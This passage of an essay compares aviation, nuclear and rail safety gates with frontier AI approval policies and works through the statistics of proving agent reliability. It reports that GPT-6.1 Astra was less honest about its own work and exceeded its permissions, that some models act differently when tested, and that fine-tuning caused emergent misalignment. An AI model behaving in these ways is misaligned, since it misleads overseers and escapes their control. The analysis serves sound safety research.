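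Nobody could confirm one of those figures by waiting for aircraft to lose both engines, but single shutdowns happen often enough to count, and the aircraft nearly always lands safely. The standard route to approval requires 250,000 engine-hours of service. At the permitted rates, that would include about 12 shutdowns for the 120-minute approval, five for 180 minutes, and two or three for longer approvals. The manufacturer must look for the cause of every shutdown and, unless the fleet is already below its target rate, fix each cause it can. It must also fly the aircraft on one engine with the worst combination of other failures that might occur in service.

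After approval, manufacturers normally report shutdown rates to the FAA every month and must give airlines the fixes needed to keep the fleet at or below the permitted rate, under the reporting rule reproduced by CustomsMobile. Under CustomsMobile's *Appendix P to Part 121*, an airline must show that it can achieve and maintain the required reliability before it gets its own approval. Twin-engine aircraft once had to stay within 60 minutes of an airfield, but the limits grew as their reliability record improved. By the time the fleet's shutdown rate had reached about 0.01, they were routinely flying 180 minutes away, according to Defense Daily.

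A manufacturer can also get approval for a new aircraft without a service record. On this "Early ETOPS" route, it must show that it has fixed relevant problems from its earlier aircraft. It must also run the engine through a long validation test and take it apart afterwards, test any new technology, and fly diversions of the maximum length. Boeing's 777 entered service in 1995 with approval for 180 minutes. The manufacturer must still track and resolve problems for at least the first 250,000 engine-hours. A combined route requires 15,000 engine-hours of service and most of the tests.

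The obvious weak point is the assumption that engines fail independently. In 2001 an Air Transat Airbus A330 developed a fuel leak over the Atlantic. The crew did not recognise it and fed fuel from the good side to the leaking one. Both engines stopped, and the pilots glided for about 19 minutes before landing in the Azores with all 306 people alive. The engines' shutdown record was no protection against a cause that affected both. The certification rule now requires an alert while there is still enough fuel to complete a diversion, allowing for a possible leak.

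The server company could copy much of ETOPS. It might stop requiring approval first for restarting services, then for clearing disks and finally for moving databases, with a lower permitted error rate at each step. It could also count a frequent, harmless event instead of a rare disaster. Suppose a fixed-code check refuses 99 out of 100 destructive commands. With full permissions, the company breaks even at 2.5 destructive errors per million tasks, so with the check the agent could issue one destructive command per 4,000 tasks. At that rate, a month's 30,000 tasks would include seven or eight such commands, which is enough to count. Without the check, the company would have to count an event that should happen about once in 400 days. As with the engines, the arithmetic fails if the agent tends to issue the commands the check misses, such as a deletion written in an unusual form.

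AI differs from aviation in two important ways. First, an ETOPS record applies to one combination of airframe and engine, and airlines keep the same engines for years. Fifty twin-engine aircraft flying 10 hours a day need 250 days to accumulate 250,000 engine-hours, while AI developers sometimes have a successor ready within weeks. Thousands of copies of an agent can accumulate operating time much faster than aircraft can, but a new model should still have to build its own record, as a new engine does. Early ETOPS, which combines heavy testing before approval with close tracking afterwards, may therefore be the better precedent. Second, some models can recognise when people are testing them and may behave differently when they are not, whereas an engine's reliability does not depend on whether anyone is inspecting it.

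### Capability thresholds

AI developers mostly set their gates by what a model can do. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* is an early comparison of three developers' policies by METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models. In all three, the developer runs tests meant to draw out the model's full capability, and promises to halt development or deployment if its safeguards are inadequate for the capability those tests reveal.

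OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets gates for biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. A model with *High* capability could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and one with *Critical* capability could open new ones. For cybersecurity, Critical means roughly that the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems with little or no human guidance. OpenAI assesses capability through automated tests and closer study by experts. Before deploying a model with High capability, it must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and for Critical capability it must also have them during development.

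Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a group of internal safety leaders reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation. The company's leadership can reject it, and a board committee oversees the decision. OpenAI says the team that does the underlying work still exists, though the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded it in July 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

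Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that OpenAI said in August 2026 it was rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or crossing thresholds that largely date from 2023. The company was also adding monitoring throughout development and introducing safeguards earlier. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the new monitoring adds about 20 percent in computing overhead.

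Under its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic also tests models against capability thresholds. Earlier versions included a pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. Version 3.0, in force since February 2026, dropped the pledge for cases where Anthropic has no significant lead over a competitor. It relies more on Frontier Safety Roadmaps, which set out planned safeguards, and on Risk Reports, which assess the danger. Anthropic judges these reports itself. *All the lab's AI safety plans* notes that the 2025 policy sent high-risk cases to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that elects some of Anthropic's directors. For risks from models with goals of their own, that policy called for an argument that Anthropic had reduced them "to acceptable levels", but it did not specify what level was acceptable.

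Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. It sets alert thresholds on its tests that should trigger before a model reaches one of these levels. An alert leads to a response plan, which internal bodies such as the AGI Safety Council review and approve. In 2025 the company added a review of the safety argument before the release of a model that has reached a relevant level.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. A developer that signs it must define measurable risk tiers for its most advanced models, including at least one tier that none of its models has reached. The developer must define the tiers by capability, and may also use a model's tendencies or an estimate of risk. Unless the risk is acceptable with a safety margin, the developer must strengthen its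 safeguards or hold the model back. The developer makes that judgement and reports it to the EU's AI Office, which can challenge it. OpenAI has published a separate framework for the Code and for California law, but OpenAI (2026) says the Preparedness Framework is still the foundation of its approach.

None of these four gates includes a maximum rate of harm. The Code comes closest because it allows a developer to use a risk estimate, but the estimate does not have to be a number.

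### The Astra and GPT-6.1 Astra decisions

In August 2026 OpenAI was developing a model called Astra, which did well enough in early tests that the company said it could not rule out Critical capability in cybersecurity. OpenAI had not classified the model as Critical, as Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) explains, but it stopped any work on Astra that did not meet its stricter security requirements. OpenAI's Amelia Glaese said staff could not proceed until their work met the requirements, however long that took, according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*. On 1 September, after further tests, the company announced in *Path to Astra* that it believed the model met the Critical threshold.

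Doubt was therefore enough to trigger the gate, and it turned out to be justified. If OpenAI had waited for a firm finding, it would have spent several more weeks developing a Critical model without the safeguards its framework requires during development. The decision fits the break-even reasoning fairly well, because delaying some of the work for a few weeks does limited harm, while the theft or escape of such a model might be irreversible. OpenAI had also acted on doubt in 2025, when its models began to show advanced capabilities in biology. But it still released the new model, as GPT-6 Astra, within days of the Critical finding. The release had stronger safeguards, and OpenAI itself judged whether they were sufficient.

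OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in late September because it did worse than GPT-6 Astra in two areas, the company's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, told the Wall Street Journal in an interview that thezvi quotes. The model was less honest about what it had and had not done. It also continued tasks without asking for permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe. Neither fault is a capability in the framework's sense, so the model failed a different kind of test. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the decision part of the normal course of business, because the model would not have been good for users.

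Railways have a formal version of this test, the French principle GAMAB (*globalement au moins aussi bon*, "overall at least as good"), which requires a new rail system to be at least as safe overall as an equivalent existing one. Such a rule is attractive because nobody has to agree on an acceptable accident rate. Similarly, OpenAI could see that the new model was more deceptive than the old one without knowing how much deception is tolerable.

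But the railway rule compares total risk, while OpenAI compared behaviour in tests. If a new server agent issued destructive commands as often as the old one but could also reach the backups, it would pass a comparison of behaviour but fail one of risk. A comparative rule also uses the previous system as its standard, so if GPT-6 Astra was already too willing to exceed its permissions, a successor that matches it is no safer. And a developer could let its models get slightly worse with each release, always within the margin of error, unless it keeps a fixed reference point or tracks the total change as the NRC does.

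### Safety cases

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) explain in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that safety-critical industries have used safety cases for decades. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that developers use them to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy. If safety cases served as a gate, nobody would train or release a model until someone had accepted the case for it.

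A case for dropping the approval requirement for the server agent might claim that the expected loss per task is below $5. That claim would rest on two others, one about how often the agent issues destructive commands, supported by the log, and one about how many of those commands the check refuses, supported by tests. A reviewer could challenge a particular step, for example by asking why the check and the agent should be expected to fail independently.

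In September 2026 OpenAI published guidelines for the case it wants to make before training a frontier model. They cover reviews of training data, tests of the model's alignment (whether it does what people want), containment and monitoring. Under the guidelines, staff should record dissent and imagine in advance how the run might go wrong. The research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist would approve the run, and OpenAI would need to be able to pause it or return to an earlier version. The company calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and says they are hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power because each new level of capability brings new and complex behaviour.

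thezvi, who summarises the guidelines, thinks they would be a large improvement but would not add up to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced model. He wants attempted misbehaviour to count as an incident even if a safeguard stops it, and would like approval to involve the board and technical staff as well as senior managers. He also distrusts arguments that list known risks and deal with them one by one. The NRC has the same worry about its own calculations. It calls the problem *completeness uncertainty*, and notes that the size of a risk nobody has analysed is difficult or impossible to determine.

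Older industries have learned that a safety case can become a formality. In 2006 a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. The official review found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the key dangers, largely because the people preparing it assumed that an aircraft that had flown for 30 years must be safe. Approval by three senior people at the company that wants to train the model gives limited protection against that kind of mistake.

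### Limits on outcomes and limits on abilities

The engineering gates mostly limit the rate of a bad outcome, such as crashes per flight hour or reactor core damage per year, or require work meant to prevent it. Most AI gates limit a model's abilities, which don't reliably predict outcomes. A model that can break into a well-protected network may never do so, and a much weaker model can still delete a customer database.

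Developers have a good reason for starting with what a model can do, which is that the expected harm is hard to estimate. They would need to know how many people will try to misuse the model, how often the safeguards will stop them, and how much damage they could have done without it. There is no accepted method for this. Leonie Koessler and colleagues recommended in 2024 that companies use risk estimates to help choose their capability thresholds, but rely mainly on the thresholds when making decisions, because the estimates were not yet reliable enough. Capability thresholds also mark the point where a developer's safety argument has to change. As long as a model cannot do something dangerous, its developer does not need to prove that the safeguards work, but once the model can, the developer needs another argument that it is safe.

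This defence is much stronger for misuse than for an agent's own conduct. A developer can't observe how many people would try to build a weapon with a model's help, but it can count how often an agent exceeds its permissions per thousand runs. OpenAI evidently had such measurements when it compared GPT-6.1 Astra with its predecessor. It could publish a maximum breach rate and tighten it as agents gain more freedom, as ETOPS does with engine shutdowns.

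Critics also object that developers loosen their thresholds once models reach them. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had ruled out releasing any model above "medium" risk, but would now consider releasing a "high" one with safeguards, and even a "critical" one if a rival had already released something similar. The change from medium to high is smaller than it sounds, because the 2023 framework rated the risk that remained after safeguards, while the 2025 one rates capability before them. The clause about rivals is harder to defend. OpenAI promises to confirm that the situation has changed, announce any adjustment, check that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's. But the clause still lets OpenAI lower its standard because a competitor was careless, and Anthropic's decision to drop its pledge in 2026 similarly makes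 its restraint depend on competitors.

Engineering regulators also loosen their rules. The FAA let twin-engine aircraft fly three times as far from an airport as before, and the NRC's 2026 proposal follows a presidential order to overhaul its regulations. But the FAA justified its decision with a falling engine shutdown rate, and the NRC must publish its proposal and take comments before finalising it. OpenAI and Anthropic can rewrite their policies without supporting data or public comment. So far, the changes OpenAI has announced for its new framework make it stricter, but whether the company will keep to it won't really be tested until a finished model fails it.

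Aviation certifies software without a numerical threshold, so the lack of one is not the worst problem with the AI gates. DO-178C instead lists objectives set before the applicant's program began, and the FAA can refuse a certificate if the manufacturer has not met them. The phrase "sufficiently minimize" provides neither a number nor a list. thezvi reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a standards body by early 2027, which could write the list. RTCA, which publishes DO-178C, is also an industry body, but its standard is effective because the FAA can keep an aircraft on the ground.

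## How much failure-free use a claim needs

The most direct evidence that a system stays within a gate's maximum failure rate is a long record of use without a failure. The server agent has completed 30,000 tasks in 30 days with no destructive error. This record is enough only if it can rule out failure rates above the gate's maximum.

### The 3/n rule

Suppose the agent makes a destructive error on any one task with probability *p*, and the tasks are independent of one another. The chance that it completes one task without an error is 1 − *p*, and the chance that it completes *n* tasks without one is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The larger *p* is, the more surprising a clean record becomes. Statisticians commonly reject a hypothesis that gave the observed result less than a 5 percent chance, so the largest failure rate they would still accept is the one for which

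(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

After *n* trials without a failure, the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n*. At 99 percent confidence the 3 becomes 4.6, and at 50 percent it becomes 0.7.

The agent's log therefore rules out rates above one error in 10,000 tasks. If the agent can take only reversible actions, the company breaks even at 25 errors in 10,000 tasks, so the log is more than long enough. With full permissions, the company breaks even at one error in 400,000 tasks, so the log is 40 times too short. The manager who thinks the log is long enough and the engineer who thinks it is too short could both be right if they are thinking of different permissions.

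The same calculation shows how hard it is to prove self-driving cars safe by driving them. Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, calculated that driverless cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show that they are no deadlier than human drivers. Google's test cars had covered about 1.3 million miles at the time.

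| Claim | Failure rate to rule out | Failure-free use needed |
|---|---|---|
| Server agent, reversible actions only | 2.5 per 1,000 tasks | 1,200 tasks (little more than a day) |
| Server agent, full permissions | 2.5 per million tasks | 1.2 million tasks (1,200 days) |
| Cars that kill no more often than human drivers | 1.09 per 100 million miles | 275 million miles (12.5 years for 100 cars driving day and night) |
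| Aircraft system with a catastrophic failure | 1 per billion hours | 3 billion hours (about 340,000 years for one aircraft) |

The figure of 275 million miles is a best case because it assumes that nobody dies. If people die at about the same rate as with human drivers, Kalra and Paddock calculate that estimating the rate to within 20 percent would take 96 deaths, or about 8.8 billion miles. Showing that the cars are 20 percent safer than human drivers would take 11 billion miles, and showing that they are 5 percent safer would take 215 billion. Injuries are common enough to make testing practical, since 3.9 million miles without one would be enough to show that the cars match the human rate.

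A larger fleet would cover the same distance in less time. With 3,000 cars, the 275 million miles would take five months. But if the cars were exactly as dangerous as human drivers, about three people would probably die during the test.

### Lowering the loss instead of extending the test

The server company can protect its databases during a test by keeping the approver, but it then pays $5 for every task. Over 1.2 million tasks that comes to $6 million, three times the loss from one destructive error. With reversible actions only, the test costs $6,000, also three times the loss from one error there. The ratio is always three because the company needs *n* = 3/*p\** clean tasks and *p\** = *B*/*L*, so the benefit it gives up while testing is *n* × *B* = 3*L*.

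A test this long may also reject a good agent. If the agent's true error rate is half the break-even rate, it has only a 22 percent chance of completing 1.2 million tasks without an error. Even an agent with a tenth of the break-even rate would fail the test about a quarter of the time. If the company accepted 50 percent confidence, as Kalra and Paddock say the car industry sometimes does for components, the test would shrink to 277 days, which is still a long time to keep one model in service.

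Reducing the possible loss is therefore often the only practical way to meet the standard. If better backups cut the loss from $2 million to $20,000, the company needs 12,000 failure-free tasks. Its log already has more than twice that many, so the company needs no new evidence about the agent.

### Why testing cannot show very high reliability

Two papers from 1993 asked whether engineers could get round these numbers for software, and both concluded that they could not. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, start with an observer who knows nothing about a program except that it has run for a time *t₀* without failing. They represent this ignorance by treating every failure rate *λ* as equally plausible beforehand. The clean run makes high rates less plausible, by a factor of e^(−*λt₀*). Averaging over the rates that remain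 plausible, the chance that the program survives a further time *t* is

*t₀* / (*t₀* + *t*).

When *t* equals *t₀*, this probability is one half, so a program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has only an even chance of running for another 1,000 without failing. For the server agent, 30 days without a failure imply an even chance of 30 more and a 7 percent chance of 400 more.

Littlewood and Strigini admit that nobody is quite this ignorant, so they also consider an observer who already has confidence in the program. Suppose this observer wants to conclude, after 1,000 hours of testing without a failure, that the program has an even chance of running for a million hours without one. In their example, the observer must have put that chance at about 46 percent before the test, so the test raised it by only about four percentage points.

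Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, examine whether finding and fixing bugs, then extrapolating the improvement, could shorten the test. In an experiment they cite, the chance of failure per input fell from 98 percent to less than 0.1 percent as programmers removed the first few bugs. If that trend continued, the program would meet an aviation-style target after 23 bugs, but the 23rd would take about 340,000 years to appear. Frequent bugs show up early, so the ones that remain are rare. Littlewood and Strigini describe data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running. Testing after a repair is also difficult because the repair may introduce a new fault.

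The other shortcut is redundancy, in which three teams write the same program separately and the system follows the majority. If each version independently fails on one input in a million, two will fail together on about three inputs in a trillion. But when John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 separately written versions on a million inputs, they found far more shared failures than independent failures would produce. Some inputs are harder than others, so different programmers get the same ones wrong.

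Testing can't show whether versions are independent either. Butler and Finelli imagine versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours but fail together once in 10 million hours. A test lasting 100 years would probably show no shared failure. Engineers who then assumed independence would overestimate the system's reliability by a factor of about 300. A company that adds a second agent to check the first has the same problem, especially if both run on the same model.

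Butler and Finelli saw only two options, demanding less reliability or giving up on measuring it by experiment, and they liked neither. Aviation regulators chose the second when they accepted detailed development objectives for software in place of a failure rate. Littlewood and Strigini thought such objectives provided far less assurance than was needed. British nuclear guidelines follow the first option. Under them, assessors must never assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands. About 30,000 realistic test demands without a failure would support a claim of that rate, and separate protective equipment has to provide the rest of the plant's safety. Narrowing the server agent's permissions similarly reduces the reliability that the agent itself has to demonstrate.

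Software can still be very reliable. Telephone switches in the Bell system reportedly met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year, but engineers knew that only after running a great many of them. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that software reliability can be measured in at least one meaningful case, and that engineers who merely follow a standard may then miss chances to reduce risk.

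### Adding what was known before the test

A *Bayesian* calculation combines test results with a *prior*, a statement of what the assessor believed before the test. Its result is more useful than a classical bound because it can give a 95 percent probability that this particular system is good enough. A classical 95 percent bound means that a system with a failure rate above the bound would have had less than a 5 percent chance of passing.

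The calculation needs a probability for every possible failure rate, and no assessor really has these probabilities. People often choose a mathematically convenient curve instead, which adds unjustified assumptions. When the data contain few or no failures, the conclusion depends heavily on those assumptions.

*Conservative Bayesian inference* requires much less from the assessor. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) applies it to self-driving cars. In its version, the assessor states only a confidence *θ* that the failure rate is no higher than some ambitious goal *ε*, and a lower bound on the failure rate that no real system could beat. Many priors fit those statements, and the method uses the one that leads to the most pessimistic conclusion.

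With no failures in the test, the worst prior is easy to describe. It puts probability *θ* exactly on the goal *ε* and all the remaining doubt just above the limit *p* that the system has to meet, where a clean record does least to expose a bad system. After *n* clean trials, the probability that the system meets the limit is then at least

*θ*(1 − *ε*)ⁿ / [*θ*(1 − *ε*)ⁿ + (1 − *θ*)(1 − *p*)ⁿ].

Suppose the server company wants to be 95 percent sure that the agent, with full permissions, makes no more than 2.5 errors per million tasks, and its engineers aimed for a tenth of that rate. The 3/*n* rule requires 1,200 days without an error. If the engineers are 90 percent confident beforehand that they met their target, the company needs only about 332. At 80 percent confidence it needs about 693, and at 50 percent about 1,309, which is more than the rule requires. Zhao and colleagues similarly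 find that the classical method can be too pessimistic or too optimistic.

So the method helps a lot if *θ* is high, but a high *θ* needs its own evidence. Zhao and colleagues suggest simulations, the record of similar systems, and formal checks of a simple safety subsystem, such as one that stops a car without using machine learning. The server company could point to its fixed-code check on destructive commands. A track record alone would have to be long. Under a formula in Littlewood and Strigini, *n* successes in *n* earlier projects justify a confidence of (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2) in the next one. To justify 90 percent, the company would need eight earlier agents and would have to know that all of them had met the target.

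### Faster and harder tests

A company can also accelerate the test. Butler and Finelli show that this works for slow systems. If a system receives one input a month and each input takes a tenth of a second to test, 16 days can replace the million or so years of testing that a flight-control computer would need. The server agent is closer to the slow system. A thousand copies, each working in its own sandbox, could finish 1.2 million tasks in little more than a day. The company would still have to judge every result, but a script can do much of that by comparing the databases before and after each task. It is harder to build sandboxes that resemble the company's real servers, with their odd configurations and half-finished repairs.

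A company can run far fewer tests if it tests only the dangerous tasks. Suppose only one task in 1,000, such as moving a database, could destroy anything. If the company runs 1,200 of these in sandboxes without an error, the upper bound is 2.5 errors per 1,000 dangerous tasks, or 2.5 per million tasks overall. That meets the standard for full permissions with a thousandth of the testing. The weak point is the assumption that the other 999 tasks are harmless. The overall bound fails if, for example, the agent can delete a live database while clearing a full disk, a task the company left out of its tests.

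Adversarial testers search for inputs that make the system fail. They find problems much faster than ordinary use does, but their results don't give a failure rate unless someone knows how often such inputs occur in practice. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) argues for a firmer statistical basis for testing autonomous vehicles on selected scenarios. Passing hard tests is also weaker evidence for software than for a bridge. A bridge that carries twice its normal load will also carry its normal load, but software has no general scale of stress, as Littlewood and Strigini point out. A program can handle every difficult case its testers invent and still fail on an ordinary input.

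### Forecasting from near failures

Most tests record only whether a system failed. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, learn more from each test by measuring how close the model came to failing. A language model can answer the same query differently each time, so a query it handles safely once may still produce a harmful answer on one attempt in 10,000. Jones and colleagues call the chance of a harmful answer the query's *elicitation probability*. Most of the danger comes from the few queries with the highest elicitation probabilities, and a larger set of queries will usually contain one with a higher probability than any in a smaller set.

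The method extrapolates from the test queries to rarer, worse ones. It measures each test query's elicitation probability *q* and converts it to a score, −log(−log *q*), that rises with *q*. It then takes the ten highest scores and fits a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high. Extending the line gives the score that only one query in 10,000, or one in 90,000, should reach. Extreme value theory gives some reason to expect a straight line, because the highest values from many different distributions follow similar patterns.

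In the main test of the method, Jones and colleagues generated requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to predict the worst one among 10,000 to 90,000, for two of Anthropic's 2024 models and their base versions. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72 percent of the time. But the average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50, so some misses must have been very large. The forecasts were too low 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries.

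An estimate that could be off by a factor of ten is useful for deciding where to look, but that is a lot of uncertainty at a gate. For the server agent, it could mean a destructive error every 40 days instead of every 400. The method also relies on only ten values, so an unlucky sample can skew the estimate, and the test set may be too small to show the shape of the extreme tail. Most of the experiments measured the probability of a particular harmful text, which a computer can calculate in one pass, but for an agent that issues a long series of commands, a company might have to rerun each task thousands of times.

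Even so, the method can reveal a problem before anything has gone wrong, which the 3/*n* rule cannot. If the agent proposes deleting a database in one of every 500 reruns of a task, engineers can find and fix the problem while the log still shows no errors. Aviation regulators get similar early warnings by counting shutdowns of a single engine.

### The assumptions behind the count

The 3/*n* rule assumes that trials are independent. If 20,000 of the agent's 30,000 tasks are the same nightly update on identical machines, they amount to far fewer than 20,000 separate trials. Based on the remaining 10,000 or so tasks, the bound should be closer to one error in 3,300 tasks than to one in 10,000. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) cites work by Kizito Salako and Xingyu Zhao, who have developed versions of the conservative method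 that allow for correlated tests.

The rule also assumes that use during the test resembles real use. Littlewood and Strigini note that the reliability of the same operating system differs greatly between sites. The server agent's log has a similar weakness because it covers only supervised work. The assumption is particularly hard to defend for learned systems.

The system must also stay the same throughout. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) requires the tests behind a reliability claim to use the same version of the software, so the server company would have to restart its count whenever it changed the model.

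Finally, the 3/*n* bound assumes that the company detects every failure. If it detects only half of the agent's destructive errors, a clean record of *n* tasks supports a bound of 6/*n*, and the company would need 2,400 days to justify full permissions. Near misses that the approver catches must also count as failures.

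## Why the same evidence proves less about a learned system

A clean record is useful only if the next task is likely to go the way the earlier ones did. Engineers have good reasons to expect that of fixed code, but weaker ones for a learned system.

### What a test shows about fixed code

Suppose the server company's nightly backup script skips any file with a space in its name. An engineer can reproduce the failure every time with such a file, then find the line that splits names at spaces and correct it. She can also measure how thorough her tests are. The specification requires the script to copy every file, so she can check that each kind of file has a test, and she can count how many of the script's branches, the alternative paths through its code, the tests have run.

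Fixed code still fails in ways nobody foresaw. The first Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 40 seconds after launch in 1996. Its engineers had reused guidance code from Ariane 4, and the new rocket's faster trajectory produced a number too large for the code to store. Other faults appear only when two processes run in a particular order, and may vanish when an engineer tries to reproduce them. But investigators can usually trace such a failure to its cause and then work out which earlier tests still count, while with a learned system they often can't do either.

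### Coverage without a specification

*Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (Zietsman, 2026) explains that, for the most critical aviation software, DO-178C requires two-way links between requirements, code and tests. If an inspector finds code that serves no requirement, that counts against the applicant even if the code works. A neural network cannot pass this inspection because its behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called *weights*, set by training, and nobody can say which requirement a given weight serves. Measuring how many branches the tests exercise doesn't help either, because the program that runs the network has few branches and a single question can exercise nearly all of them.

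Testers can still try to cover the inputs to an agent that reads ordinary language, but they can't list them all. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on 165 web-research tasks and 26 customer-service tasks. They reworded each task five ways without changing its meaning and, in separate runs, made tools fail at random with 20 percent probability. Most models handled the tool failures well, but on the research tasks several became much less accurate when only the wording changed. A passed test is therefore good evidence about the request as the tester phrased it, but weaker evidence about the same request in a user's words.

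People who write tests also struggle to define correct behaviour. The customer-service benchmark originally had 50 airline tasks, but an outside review found errors in 24, such as wrong answer keys and ambiguous instructions. Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26, and the models' accuracy rose. Faulty tests can fail a good system, but gaps in coverage are the larger problem at an approval gate because they make a system look safer than it is.

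Specifying results instead of steps partly solves this problem. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 507 business tasks, such as refunds and insurance claims. After each attempt, a program inspects the company's records and rejects wrong, missing or extra changes. The server company's script, which compares its databases before and after each task, works the same way. It detects a deleted database even if the system deleted it in a way nobody foresaw, but it misses kinds of damage that nobody thought to check for.

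### One success and many attempts

If a script passes a test once, it will pass again from the same starting state. A language model normally chooses each word partly at random, to a degree set by its *temperature*. At temperature zero it should always choose the most likely word, but small rounding differences in the hardware still change the output. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran three models on 500 programming tasks, with two harnesses and two temperature settings, ten times each. Under identical settings, single-run scores varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Runs often diverged within the first few percent of their text, and later steps built on the difference. If a developer repairs an agent and its score rises by three points, the increase may be due only to random variation.

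Rabanser and colleagues ran every task five times, at temperature zero where the model allowed it. They scored the consistency of each task as

(2*p* − 1)²,

where *p* is the share of runs that succeeded. An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. Consistency was low for all 15 models, and smaller models often did as well as larger ones or better. Over 24 months of releases accuracy rose steadily, but overall reliability, which also covers robustness and how well an agent predicts its own failures, improved only slightly. Two benchmarks with one harness each are a narrow basis for a claim about the whole industry, and the customer-service tasks did show moderate gains.

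An agent that succeeds 95 percent of the time has a 36 percent chance (0.95²⁰) of succeeding 20 times in a row. Li and colleagues ran each of the business tasks 20 times. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.5 percent of attempts but completed only 47.5 percent of the tasks every time. Kimi-K3 succeeded in 57.4 percent of attempts and completed 17.6 percent of the tasks every time. *Bank-World* (2026) reports a smaller test of 25 banking tasks with eight attempts each. In one setting, the best of four models succeeded on all eight attempts for eight of the tasks, and the worst did so for none.

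The averages don't show how much Claude Opus 5's reliability varied by task. It completed nearly half of the 507 tasks on all 20 attempts and succeeded about 36 percent of the time on the rest. If all the tasks had been equally hard for it, it would have completed only about one in 3,500 on all 20 attempts. A company could drop approval for the tasks it always completed and keep it for the others. But 20 successes in a row rule out only failure rates above about 14 percent, which is not nearly enough for a task that could destroy a database.

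Because of this randomness, passing a test once doesn't show that the agent will pass the next time, and assuming that it will makes the agent look more reliable than it is. Randomness is much less of a problem for the server agent's log, because the results of 30,000 tasks already reflect this variation. It matters more when an investigator replays an incident. If a failure occurs in one run out of 100, ten replays will miss it about 90 percent of the time, so ten clean replays are weak evidence that a repair worked.

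### Repairs with distant effects

Zietsman explains that under DO-330, the companion aviation standard for software tools, a maker must requalify a tool when it changes, but can use an impact analysis to show which earlier evidence remains valid. This works for fixed code because engineers can trace what depends on the changed lines, but retraining a model changes weights that many unrelated behaviours share.

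In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues *fine-tuned* GPT-4o, meaning that they trained the finished model further on a small set of examples, in this case 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect they named *emergent misalignment*. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI got the same result in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) with wrong advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. They asked each model 44 questions, most of them unrelated to its training. After training on bad car advice, GPT-4o suggested robbing a bank to a user who needed money quickly. Models trained on correct advice showed no such change. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice, which is worrying because a reviewer is less likely to notice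 subtle errors.

Real repairs seldom consist of thousands of wrong answers. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) cites an argument by Minder and colleagues that such narrow data is an unrealistic stand-in for full training. Wang and colleagues found that the resulting misalignment depended on the share of wrong answers in the data. Natural text written by people caused it only when the original model was already slightly misaligned or the fine-tuned one had become slightly incoherent. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) reports that the misalignment also varies across test questions. Some repairs stay fairly local. In *Mind the Gaps* (2026), a method that changes a few parts of a model to fix one programming problem shifted a measure of unrelated code by 0.14 and 2.03 percent in two large models and by 4.11 percent in a small one.

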